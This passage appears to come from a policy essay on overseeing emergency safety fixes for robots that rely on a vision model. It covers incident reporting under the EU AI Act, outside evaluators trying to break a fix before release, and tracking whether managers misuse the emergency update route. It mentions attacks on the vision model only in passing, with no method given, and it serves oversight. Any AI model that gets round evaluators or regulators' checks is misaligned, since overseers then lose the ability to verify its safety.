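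Incident reports are useful mainly for the next emergency. The EU's AI Act will generally allow firms up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. By then the firm would have finished its full test programme. It would see signs of a problem within hours from its own count of laser-brake interventions, so it should give the regulator that count directly. For military systems, the model practices recommend agreeing beforehand which incidents need an investigation, who conducts it and how much of the result to publish. Secrecy makes it hardest to agree on how much to publish.

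Outside evaluators can check the work of people who have a stake in the result, but only if they already have access and a contract when the attack begins. Their testing need not delay the release. The firm could install the fix on 20 robots while the evaluators try to break it, and agree in advance to return those robots to the crawling mode if the evaluators succeed. The evaluators should test the same build that the robots use, to avoid the kind of configuration error that kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

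The simplest way to check whether the emergency route has become routine is to count the updates sent through it. If the firm sends 2 of its 40 updates that way, it is using the route as intended. If it sends 20, either attacks have become so common that the firm should rely less on the vision model, or the ten-day programme is too slow and managers are using the emergency route to avoid it. A regulator who sees the count each quarter can ask the firm which explanation applies.
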